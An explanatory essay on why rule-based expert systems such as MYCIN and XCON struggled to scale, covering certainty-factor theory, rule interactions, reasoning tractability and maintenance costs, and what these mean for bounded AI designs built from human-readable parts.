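# Why Rule-Based Expert Systems Failed to Scale, and What That Implies for Bounded, Human-Readable AI

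## What rule-based expert systems were, and what bounded AI designs propose

An expert system is a computer program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written as explicit rules, to problems in one domain, such as choosing an antibiotic or working out which cables are missing from a computer order. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, companies bought them eagerly in the 1980s, and both groups largely moved on during the 1990s. The reasons they moved on matter again because some AI safety researchers want to build AI from parts that people can read, with limits stated in advance. One objection is that the builders of expert systems already tried this and could not make it scale. The strength of this objection depends on what went wrong, and on whether it would still go wrong if some of the parts learned from data.

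### Rules, working memory and the inference engine

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, is the best-documented of the early systems. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) that they wanted an expert system to solve complex problems at an expert level, work in a way people could understand, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily.

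A rule, or production rule, is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this". Builders keep the full set of rules, called the rule base, separate from the inference engine, the program that selects rules and applies them to the facts of a case. Those facts sit in a working memory, which changes as rules fire. The Cogsweb Project's *The Rulebase*, a textbook page, gives a cartoon example in which working memory holds the facts that the birdcage is open, Tweetie is in it, and Sylvester is in the room. These match the conditions of Rule 31, so it fires, and the engine replaces the fact that the cage is open with the fact that it is closed. Rule 31 then no longer matches, but a rule that requires a closed cage might.

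In an ordinary program one procedure calls another, whereas rules affect each other only by changing working memory. A companion page, *Production Systems Are Modular*, concludes from this that an author can alter or replace any rule without modifying the rest. Van Melle makes a weaker claim in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, that authors could add, delete or change a MYCIN rule without "drastically" affecting overall performance.

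An engine can run rules in two directions. Forward chaining, which goes from facts to conclusions, was the method used by R1, the program that configured VAX minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A customer's order went into working memory. The engine found every rule whose conditions matched, applied one of them (assigning a disk drive to a controller, for instance), and repeated the process until no rules were left to apply. When several rules matched, the engine gave priority to one that used all the facts another used plus others, on the assumption that its author had written it for a special case. McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes a test on 50 orders, in which the average order had 90 components and took 1,056 rule firings.

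Backward chaining works from a goal to the facts needed to establish it. The engine retrieves the rules that could establish the goal and treats any unknown condition in them as a new goal. If no rule can settle a condition, the program asks the user. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which is why using it felt like a consultation.

### Four rules at work

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints part of a session in which MYCIN had to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. A reader needs only four rules to follow it. The number after each conclusion is a certainty factor, from −1 to 1, that measures how strongly the conclusion would hold if the conditions were definitely true.

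- RULE009: if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, it is *Neisseria* (0.8).
- RULE003: if the culture came from a sterile source, and the organism matches members of its category in its use of oxygen, each matching member is a candidate identity (0.9).
- RULE037: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch it in hospital, its category is the *Enterobacteriaceae* (0.8).
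- RULE027: a rule about oxygen use, which in this case had concluded "facultative" (0.8) and "anaerobic" (0.2).

The goal is to identify the organism, so the engine retrieves the rules that conclude an identity, including RULE009 and RULE003. RULE009 fails because the organism is a rod. RULE003 depends on the organism's category, which is not yet in working memory, so the engine makes the category a subgoal and retrieves RULE037. Three of that rule's four conditions already hold. The fourth concerns where the patient caught the infection. Working memory does not contain this information and no rule can conclude it, so the program prompts the physician for the answer.

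If the physician answers no, all the conditions of RULE037 hold, and the least certain of them is oxygen use, at 0.8. MYCIN multiplies that minimum by the rule's own certainty of 0.8, which gives the category a certainty of 0.64. The engine then returns to RULE003, compares the organism with the members of the family, and records each match, such as *E. coli*, as a candidate. A forward-chaining engine with the same four rules would reach the same conclusion if the hospital fact were already in memory, but it would not prompt the physician for that fact.

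Before answering a question, the physician could type WHY. In the printed session, MYCIN responded that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed the three conditions it had already established, then the missing one and the conclusion that would follow, with the label RULE037. A second WHY printed the reason for finding the category, which was that RULE003 used it to find the organism's identity. The physician could also type HOW with the number of any line on the screen to see how the program had established it. When the physician did this for the conclusion that the organism was facultative, the program showed RULE027 and both of its certainty factors. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

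All of these answers come from one record, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules the engine tried, whether each succeeded, and why any failed. A subgoal appears beneath the rule that required it, so the system answers WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The system can also use the tree to explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In a session that van Melle prints, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, and the reply gives the rule that could have concluded streptococcus and the condition in that rule that was already false.

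MYCIN generated these explanations automatically from its rules. Its developers composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule as soon as somebody added it. Such systems were auditable because the text on the screen was a translation of the same rule that the engine executed. To audit a system is to check, from its own records and structure, what it did, why, and whether the reason was sound. The history tree shows what happened and which rule led to it. Whether the reason was sound is harder to check. Scott and colleagues say that printing the rules is enough explanation if the rules adequately show why the program acted.

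### From DENDRAL to the bust

Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic compounds from mass-spectrometer data. It was the first AI program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general problem-solving methods. MYCIN grew out of it from 1972 and reached about 500 rules. Feigenbaum also gave the name "knowledge engineering" to the work of getting knowledge from experts and writing it in a form a machine can use. DEC put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and later renamed it XCON. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and almost every account of expert systems repeated the example. Money followed, about $1 billion in 1985 alone according to an estimate in Senator (2026), *Implications for AI Research*.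 Start-ups sold "shells" (inference engines with no rules in them) and specialised workstations to run them. The industry declined towards the end of the decade, as general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised hardware and buyers found the systems brittle and expensive to maintain.

Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, describes tool vendors going out of business in 1987 and 1988. It also counts several hundred mid-sized to large systems in use at the start of 1990, plus several thousand smaller ones, and reports that the companies using them were increasingly confident. These counts are rough, since they came from vendors, customers and telephone calls, and the newsletter's staff admit to having "massaged" them until they agreed. Its forecasts were also too high. It predicted sales of 7,000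 mid-sized tools in 1989, but only about 4,500 were sold. Even so, the number of systems in use is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technique simply did not work, and some of the bankruptcies had more to do with cheap workstations than with rules.

### Three meanings of "failed to scale"

People who say that expert systems failed to scale may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

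"Failed to scale" can mean that the systems could not cover more cases. R1's early history shows what covering more involved. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that his first prototype took about three man-months, had some 250 rules and configured simple orders correctly. He guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the program had about 750 rules. (Some accounts give R1 480 rules, but that figure includes only the rules about configuration. The full total in June 1980 was 772, and the rest held more general knowledge.) Six experts then checked its work on 50 test orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Special situations had demanded twice as much knowledge as the basic task, but in this narrow domain one builder could still add the rules for them in less than a man-year.

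Failing to scale can also mean that the systems could not absorb change. A rule base may handle every current order and go wrong next month, when the company brings out a new machine. According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, about 35 percent of the rules that DEC added after R1's first version dealt with new types of computer, and more care in 1979 could not have avoided that work.

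The remaining meaning of "failed to scale" is that writing the rules and keeping them current took more skilled labour than the owner could afford. XCON had good coverage, configuring over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders by 1986. Bobrow and colleagues nevertheless call its maintenance costly, though well worth it to DEC. By 1989, Communications of the ACM reports, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, and few other firms could sustain anything similar. Senator explains the poor market for shells in the same way. The main expense was acquiring and representing domain knowledge, and an empty shell left all of that to the customer.

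### Bounded architectures

A bounded architecture is an AI design meant to let people understand its parts, connections and limits well enough to predict what the whole system can do. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, uses the term "predictably boundable systems". Convergence Analysis's *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025) requires that a bounded system's specification be enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage.

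By contrast, developers of a single neural network trained end to end choose the training data and the objective, and training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Any intermediate steps the network uses are encoded in those weights. The network has no rule base where a reader could look up a counterpart to RULE037, and its developers often have to try it to learn what it can do.

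A bounded architecture can include learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, as long as the designers know where those components are and what passes in and out of them. Conjecture accepts either a neural network or conventional code for a given step, provided that nothing unaccounted for happens in that step. Convergence Analysis has in mind systems that can combine one or more learned models with a scaffold (hand-written code that calls a model, gives it tools and limits what it may do), output filters and human oversight. The properties that matter are then those of the whole system, because a scaffold can make a model more capable than it was alone and a monitor can make it less capable.

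MYCIN shows where a learned component would fit. The physician had to type in the organism's gram stain and shape. A modern version might use a neural network to identify both from the microscope slide and pass "gram-negative, rod" to the same rules. Those two values would be the module interface, meaning the messages or values that one part of a system passes to another. From there on, the trace would look as it did in the 1970s, but a HOW question about the gram stain would end with the network's output instead of the physician's answer.

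### Five possible causes

The record of expert systems suggests five possible causes of failure.

- Encoding cost is the labour of writing knowledge down for the first time; for R1, describing the 420 components that DEC then supported took about three man-months before anyone counted the rules.
- Change cost is the labour of keeping written knowledge correct as the world changes.
- A hidden interaction is an effect of one part on another that neither part shows when read alone, as when a new rule at DEC obliged the staff to redesign a whole set of them.
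- A coverage gap is a case that no written rule or description anticipates, and its symptom is brittleness, a sharp loss of reliability outside what the authors foresaw.
- Missing justification is the absence of the reason why a rule is true, so that a reader can follow the rule but not judge it; William Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that only an appeal to underlying models of disease could support the links MYCIN's rules made between data and hypotheses.

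## Formal results on how rules interact and how fast they can be used

The theory of hidden interactions begins with an ambiguity in the word "modular". *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013, the online edition of a 1986 workshop paper) distinguishes two meanings. Syntactic modularity means that an author can add a rule without editing the old ones. Rule-based systems have it by design. Semantic modularity means that a rule stays valid whatever other rules an author adds or removes.

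It is easy to confuse a program that still runs with one whose rules are still right. Davis had earlier pointed out that one can delete rule after rule from many production systems and still get some sort of reasonable behaviour, whereas deleting a procedure from an ordinary program usually cripples it. This is good evidence that a production system still runs after deletions, but it doesn't show whether the remaining rules are still right.

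Some rules are modular in both senses. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further rule about lines can make that false. MYCIN's rule that a round, gram-negative organism is *Neisseria* with certainty 0.8 is different, because the 0.8 leaves room for other evidence. Heckerman and Horvitz argued that such uncertain rules are rarely semantically modular. Buchanan and Shortliffe had already conceded in 1984 that many of MYCIN's rules lacked this property, but there was not yet a definition precise enough to derive consequences from.

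### What a certainty factor measures

The certainty factor on a rule measures how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A factor of −1 means that the evidence disproves the hypothesis, 0 that it makes no difference, and 1 that it proves the hypothesis. When two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the factors as x + y − xy.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman illustrates this with Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "alarm" with a factor of only 0.5. Mrs Gibbons is more reliable, so hers gets 0.9. The two calls combine to give 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. Another rule, "if alarm, then burglary", has a factor of 0.99, and multiplying 0.95 by 0.99 gives 0.94 for burglary.

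It took some time to work out what these numbers meant in terms of probability. MYCIN's designers had defined a positive factor as the fraction of the distance from the current probability to 1 that the evidence covers, and a negative one as the fraction of the distance down to 0. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), which also dates from the mid-1980s, showed that this definition makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. If the probability starts at 0.4, applying a factor of 0.7 and then one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while applying them in the reverse order gives 0.76.

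Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties that the designers had wanted. Order should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, equal and opposite factors should cancel, and so on. He then worked out which probabilistic quantities have all of these properties. They turn out to be the increasing functions of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Writing λ for that ratio, the version that reproduces MYCIN's combining formula exactly is

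CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when λ is below 1.

### Why one number per rule is not enough

How far a piece of evidence should move somebody's belief can depend on what that person already knows. A complete notation therefore needs three arguments, CF(H,E,e), where H is the hypothesis, E the new evidence and e whatever came before. Heckerman and Horvitz define semantic modularity as the condition

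CF(H,E,e) = CF(H,E,∅)

for every e that might be known when E arrives. The factor has to be the same with e in hand as with nothing in hand. Anyone who writes a single number on a rule assumes this equation, knowingly or not.

The likelihood ratio shows what the assumption costs. With earlier evidence included, the ratio is p(E | H, e) divided by p(E | not H, e). If the factor must not move with e, the ratio must not move either. Heckerman and Horvitz report a proof that this holds for all the evidence bearing on H if and only if

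p(E | H, e) = p(E | H) and p(E | not H, e) = p(E | not H).

This is conditional independence, which requires that once we know whether H is true, one piece of evidence doesn't help predict another. The condition must hold both when H is true and when H is false, and the false case causes most of the problems.

Their urn example shows why. Suppose first that there are two urns, one with a white ball and two black ones, the other with two white and one black. Somebody draws balls from one of the urns, putting each back. A white ball is half as likely from the first urn as from the second (1/3 against 2/3), so it counts against the first urn with a factor of −0.5. This factor is the same on every draw, so the rule is modular.

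Suppose there are three urns, equally likely at the start. Urn 1 holds one white ball and one black, urn 2 holds two white balls, and urn 3 holds two black. The person again puts each ball back after drawing it. How strongly does a black ball support urn 1?

| | Chance of black from urn 1 | Chance of black from the other urns still possible | Likelihood ratio | Certainty factor for urn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
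| Before any draw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| After a white ball | 1/2 | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Before any draw, "not urn 1" means urn 2 or urn 3 with equal chances. Urn 2 never gives a black ball and urn 3 always does, so the chance of black is 1/2, the same as from urn 1, and drawing a black ball does not change belief in urn 1. A white ball rules out urn 3, leaving urn 2 as the only alternative to urn 1, so a black ball drawn after it proves that the urn is urn 1. The rule "if black, then urn 1" therefore needs a factor of 0 before any draw and 1 after a white ball.

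The draws are independent for any given urn, but "not urn 1" is a mixture of the other urns, and each new ball changes their relative probabilities. In general, when there are more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover every possibility, the independence condition is incompatible with updating a hypothesis on several pieces of evidence. Diagnostic problems rarely have only two possible answers, and MYCIN's main question, the identity of an organism, had many.

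An author can still express the urn puzzle as rules by writing one for each combination of earlier draw and current draw. Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* gives such a set for the same puzzle with jelly beans, using six rules to cover two draws for a single jar. The rules are correct, but a reader would have trouble telling from them that there are three jars with different contents.

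### The burglar alarm and the earthquake

The second failure can occur even with an ordinary number of hypotheses. Mr Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm and turns on the radio. If the newscast reports an earthquake, he should become more confident that the alarm really rang and less confident that there was a burglary, because the earthquake explains the ringing.

A rule base can easily get this backwards. In Heckerman's version, the newscast supports "earthquake" with a factor of 0.9998, "earthquake" supports "alarm" with 0.95, and "alarm" supports "burglary" with 0.99. Each rule looks sensible alone, but multiplying the factors along the chain makes news of an earthquake count as evidence of a burglary, with a factor of about 0.94.

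Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not fix this. If nobody had telephoned, an earthquake would be irrelevant to whether there was a burglar, but the new rule would still lower belief in one. Getting every case right requires rules for combinations of calls and newscasts. If the newscast is garbled and Mr Holmes has to piece it together from many clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

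Heckerman traces these failures to two habits that are safe in logic but unsafe with uncertain beliefs. The first is using a conclusion while ignoring how it was reached. If a neighbour's call raises belief that the alarm went off, belief in a burglary should rise too, but it should not rise if the belief in the alarm comes from an earthquake. The second is applying a rule while ignoring what else is known, which is the mistake in the attempted repair.

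### How much harm it did

A theorem showing that a program's numbers are wrong does not prove that its decisions are wrong, and MYCIN's decisions mostly seem to have been good. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, acknowledges many defects. Splitting a rule such as "if A or B or C, then D" into three separate rules could change the result, because each could add its own support. Certainty factors also approached 1 quickly as supporting rules accumulated. Eight or nine rules of moderate strength could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and under the original formula one contrary rule of 0.8 then lowered it to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2 at which the program stopped considering it. The developers changed the formula in about 1977, and the same two figures then combined to give 0.99.

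MYCIN's developers considered a more rigorous scheme in 1976 but did not implement it, partly for lack of time but largely because the program's performance was already excellent. They also accepted a criticism that explains some of this success. MYCIN had to find a cluster of leading candidates, and if it had needed the single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the highest certainty factor identified it.

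*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) provides a more direct measurement. It compared ways of combining evidence using the same knowledge from Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease that covered 51 conditions. One method assumed that findings were independent given each disease. Another added the assumption behind certainty factors, that findings were also independent given the absence of each disease. On 24 usable cases, each method chose the reference diagnosis 17 times. The pathologist who had supplied the knowledge preferred the probabilities from the method without the extra assumption, giving them an average rating of 8.52 out of 10, compared with 7.33 for the method with it.

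The ratings came from one expert and a small sample, and the difference between them reached a significance level of only 0.07. But its direction matches the theory, which predicts that the extra assumption flattens differences between rival hypotheses. In Heckerman's example, three hypotheses are equally likely at first, and each finding has probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 under them respectively. As such findings accumulate, the probability of the first hypothesis should approach 1, but with the extra assumption the probabilities of the first two each approach one half. In Pathfinder the flattening occasionally helped because it partly offset the double counting of related findings. So a system can perform well with faulty arithmetic, but finding out whether it does requires testing the whole system.

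### Certain rules and influence diagrams

The result has two important limits. First, it does not apply to categorical rules, which hold with certainty. If E proves H, it does so whatever else is learned. Heckerman and Horvitz add the condition that beliefs be monotonic, meaning that nothing learned later can cancel a conclusion. This condition matters for R1, whose rules carried no certainty factors. Because R1's engine gave priority to special-case rules, a new one took over some of the cases an old rule had handled, even though the old rule's text stayed the same. Categorical rules can therefore interact too, in a way the theorem does not cover.

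The other limit is that a different notation, the influence diagram, recovers a weaker kind of modularity. It has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. (Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, are close relatives and work the same way here.) In Mr Holmes's case, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm". The table for "alarm" has four entries, and Heckerman sets the chance of ringing at 0.01 with neither cause, 0.2 with an earthquake alone, 0.95 with a burglary alone and 0.96 with both.

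The interaction that made the rules fail is now represented in one visible place, so nobody has to write a rule linking earthquakes to burglaries. Heckerman puts the prior chance of a burglary at 1 in 10,000. With his other figures, knowing that the alarm rang raises it to about 0.9 percent, and then hearing of an earthquake on the news lowers it to about 0.08 percent.

Suppose Mr Holmes then realises that it is the first of April and his neighbour has reason to play a trick on him. The author adds a node for the prank and an arrow from it to "phone call". The author has to revise only the table for "phone call", because no other node has gained or lost an incoming arrow. This kind of modularity is weaker than what people had claimed for rules, since the author has to think about which arrows to draw. But unlike a list of rules, the diagram shows where a change can do harm.

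A drawback of belief networks is that the table for a node doubles in size with each yes-or-no cause that points to it, so a node with ten causes needs 1,024 entries unless the network's author finds a shortcut. Even so, the argument for them persuaded one of the people it was aimed at, Edward Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Buchanan. He and Heckerman later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which sets out the limits of the older method and recommends the newer one.

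### Learned modules that pass only a score

Heckerman and Horvitz wrote about rules dictated by experts, but their derivation does not depend on where the numbers came from, so it applies equally to learned components that each pass a confidence score to another part of a system.

Suppose a machine is as likely to have a certain fault as not, and two neural networks check for it. Each is nine times as likely to raise an alarm when the fault is present as when it is absent, so each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the odds of a fault are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 percent. If the second network repeats the first because it reads the same sensor in the same way, its alarm adds no evidence, and the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The chance that there is no fault is then 1 in 10, but a receiving module that multiplies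 the two ratios calculates it as 1 in 82.

MYCIN's formula would make the same mistake. A likelihood ratio of 9 corresponds to a certainty factor of 8/9, and two of those combine to 80/81, which is the factor for a ratio of 81. Heckerman illustrates the error with an example from a 1986 paper by Henrion, in which radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died at Chernobyl. The reports should count for much less once a listener learns that they all came from one source, but the certainty-factor model gives them the same weight in both cases.

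Most real cases fall between full independence and repetition. In these cases, the correct multiplier for the second report is the probability of that report given the fault and the first report, divided by its probability given no fault and the first report. Someone has to measure this ratio on cases where both networks ran, and again after either is retrained, because it can't be determined by inspecting either network alone. This is a hidden interaction in the strict sense, and it can arise even when each module is perfectly calibrated. Teams of AI agents that use one another's messages can make the same error.

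To avoid counting the same evidence twice, each message between modules needs at least a record of the evidence it rests on, so that the receiver can tell when two messages share a source. Where sources overlap only in part, the receiver also needs a measured figure for how the reports depend on each other.

The interface must also make clear whether a score is a change in belief or a final probability. Take a fault with prior odds of 1 to 9, and two modules with independent evidence of ratio 9 each. If each module includes the prior in its answer, each reports 50 percent. A receiver that multiplies the reported odds gets 1 to 1, although the right answer is 9 to 1, because the low prior has gone in twice. Pathfinder offers a cautionary case. Its original method, loosely based on a rival theory of evidence, mixed the prior into the score for every finding and also ignored findings that counted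 against a disease. It reached the reference diagnosis in only 12 of the 24 cases, and the expert's average rating was 0.03 out of 10. (Heckerman suspected that ignoring the contrary findings did more of the damage.)

Finally, the earthquake example shows that the receiver needs information about whether a belief rests on causes or on effects. "Alarm: 0.95" should lead to different conclusions about burglars depending on whether the evidence was a neighbour's phone call (an effect of the alarm) or the ground shaking (a possible cause).

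A designer could instead train another network to combine the scores, and it might learn the dependencies from examples. But it would learn them for those particular modules, so if one were replaced, the combined scores might no longer be reliable. The system would again be modular only in the syntactic sense that its parts fit together and it still runs.

### Expressiveness against speed

Even if all the rules are certain, it still takes time to work out what they imply. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more a formal language can express, the harder it is to reason in it correctly.

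They start from the fact that an expressive language lets an author leave things open. If a university database lists two computer science courses, a program can answer "how many are there?" by counting them. Suppose someone adds that csc148 or csc149, or both, are also computer science courses, and that no computer science course except csc373 has an odd number. There are now three such courses, but the program can't find this by counting entries. It has to rule out csc149, whose number is odd, and infer that csc148 is the third course.

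Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides that n either-or facts can create 2ⁿ cases, so 30 of them can create about a billion. In full first-order logic, the standard formal language with "all", "some", "or" and "not", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement follows from others. Without "all" and "some", an algorithm can always decide, but computer scientists strongly believe that none can do so quickly in the worst case.

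Reasoning can be hard even in a simple language. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) examines a small language for describing classes of things, without "or" or "not". An author could write "a person with at least one child, all of whose children are doctors". The program's task is to tell whether one description covers everything that fits another. With three of the language's operators, the time needed grows at worst with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding a fourth operator, which narrows a relation (turning "child" into "male child", for example), makes the task as hard as working out implications in propositional logic, a problem thought to have no fast general solution.

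They called this sudden change a "computational cliff". Designers cannot rely on intuition to predict where it will occur. Two other additions, one for minimum numbers ("at least two children") and one for chains of relations ("child of a child"), look more ambitious but do not cause such a change.

Levesque and Brachman recommended restricting the language because a robot cannot wait indefinitely for a subroutine to work out whether it is raining. AT&T later accepted similar restrictions in the language behind its configurators. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, disagreed after considerable experience with one of the restricted systems. They accepted the trade-off between expressiveness and speed but thought it was wrong to optimise for worst-case time, since the worst case may be rare and a slow answer may be worth having. They also argued that users who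 cannot express a definition in the restricted language either enter the concept as an unexplained primitive, which the system then cannot classify, or build a different mechanism outside the language for each application.

I think this last point is the strongest for anyone who wants to audit a system, because the language's guarantees don't cover knowledge in an improvised mechanism.

Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge, tried to combine expressiveness with speed. *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction* (Yuret, 1997) explains that users wrote and asked questions in one expressive language, while the system kept a second copy of the knowledge in forms suited to dozens of specialised inference engines, each fast on its own class of problem. This helps with common questions, but it cannot make every question easy.

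### What stays the same, and what might go wrong

Two older problems concern how much an author has to write down. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. In the birdcage example, a logical statement that closing the cage makes it closed does not imply that Tweetie is still inside or that Sylvester is still in the room. The author has to add those facts, and with 50 actions and 100 facts there could be nearly 5,000 such additions.

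Production systems avoid most of this work by leaving every fact in working memory until a rule removes it. Whoever writes an action then has to list everything it changes. If a rule moves the cage to the kitchen but updates only the cage's location, working memory will still place Tweetie in the living room.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. Turning the key starts the car, provided that the battery is charged, there is fuel in the tank, there is no potato in the exhaust pipe, and so on with no obvious end. Any such list will miss some case, so the problem is a general source of coverage gaps.

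A rule writer who cannot list every exception can write a default, such as "the car starts unless there is information to the contrary." Levesque and Brachman thought defaults essential for coping with incomplete knowledge, but noted that the best formal accounts of them made reasoning harder still. The writer can instead attach a probability to the rule. Heckerman explains that a burglary does not always set off the alarm, because hidden mechanisms can stop it, and the probability summarises all of them. This saves the writer from listing the exceptions but discards the information about which one applies, so uncertain rules interact in ways their text does not show.

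### Which results depend on hand-written knowledge

The independence result applies to any system whose parts exchange uncertain conclusions, whether a person wrote those parts or training produced them. Writing rules by hand adds another difficulty, because certainty factors require the expert to judge how strongly a symptom points to a disease, while physicians are more comfortable judging how often a disease produces a symptom. Pathfinder's expert found likelihood ratios much harder to supply than ordinary conditional probabilities. Learning from data can remove that difficulty and fill in the large tables of an influence diagram, provided there are enough examples of each combination.

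The trade-off between expressiveness and speed also holds no matter who or what writes the rules. It applies to any system that must draw all and only the correct conclusions from explicit statements, including the formal world models on which some researchers hope to base safety guarantees. A neural network can answer quickly because it doesn't have to be correct in every case. If a designer adds a component that must prove the answer safe, the trade-off applies to that component.

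The frame and qualification problems depend much more on rules being written by hand. A network trained to predict the next state of a room from the current one needs no statement that the bird stays in the cage, and it can learn many exceptions that no author would think to list. It may still be wrong about situations unlike its training data. Both problems also return in any part of the system that people still write by hand, including the limits on what it may do. A rule that forbids an agent to change anything outside its task has to define which side effects count as changes, and a list of permitted actions has to include when each one is safe.

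## Production records: keeping XCON and later configurators up to date

Rules that hold with certainty avoid the problems of certainty factors, but people still have to rewrite them when the facts they describe change. The best record of that work comes from XCON, DEC's configuration program, which began as R1. Its rules were categorical, so errors in combining certainty factors cannot explain why they became so expensive to maintain.

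DEC sold computers with many options instead of a few standard systems, so most of its machines were one of a kind. About a fifth of the orders it received were missing parts. XCON had to add them, fit everything into cabinets and backplanes (the slotted panels that hold circuit boards), and draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Technical editors had done this by hand, and DEC had tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary programs.

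The project was also lucky to start with the VAX. DEC's older PDP-11 line had over ten times as many components and looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the PDP-11.

### Seven years of growth

After the 50-order test, DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly soon. But between May and December 1980, assembly plant staff reported problems with about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and mistaken complaints about correct configurations. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly one order in six. McDermott attributed the problems to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

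The rule base grew quickly in the same months, mostly because XCON was given jobs that nobody had originally asked for. Of the 350 rules that McDermott's group and DEC added between June and December 1980, about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing, and the other 250 were for the new jobs. One plant manager, for instance, complained that XCON always added the missing components to incomplete orders. The plant preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest, so XCON needed about 50 rules to configure such orders a second time without the additions. Customer-specific constraints took another 100 rules, and floor plans for the customer's computer room took 100 more.

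*R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) continues the account from inside DEC, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last count.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 772 in the old version, about 500 in a rewritten one | McDermott for the first, McDermott for the second |
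| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About a year after delivery | 1,000 | Polit |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Soloway and colleagues add that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) puts the yearly change slightly lower, at 40 to 50 percent of as many as 6,000 rules. With 6,000 rules, that is at least 46 a week.

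XCON was growing by about 1,000 rules a year in the mid-1980s, so even if the 3,100 changes include new rules, about two-thirds must have been revisions of existing ones. In 1980, by contrast, McDermott added the second pass and the customer constraints with almost no change to existing rules.

XCON nevertheless became accurate. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, gives 95 to 98 percent accuracy and 80,000 orders by 1986. That accuracy is consistent with Bobrow and colleagues' figure of over 97 percent. Estimates of the savings differ more. The lecture page gives $25 million a year, while DEC, which sold computers to AI developers, gave a figure of $40 million that included a related system.

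The work required unusual training. DEC planned a group of 12, five of whom would maintain and develop the program, and each of these five needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, where McDermott worked, before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained maintainers through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

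### Why categorical rules were hard to change

The University of Texas at Austin's teaching page *OPS-5 Rules* gives an invented rule in XCON's style. Roughly translated, if the current goal is to assign a power supply to a cabinet, the figure for amps is above 5, and the cabinet has more than 7 units of space, the rule adds a power supply of type PS101, deletes the goal, subtracts 7 from the space, and makes adding a power cord the next goal. One of the three conditions and two of the four actions deal only with moving the program from one job to the next, not with hardware.

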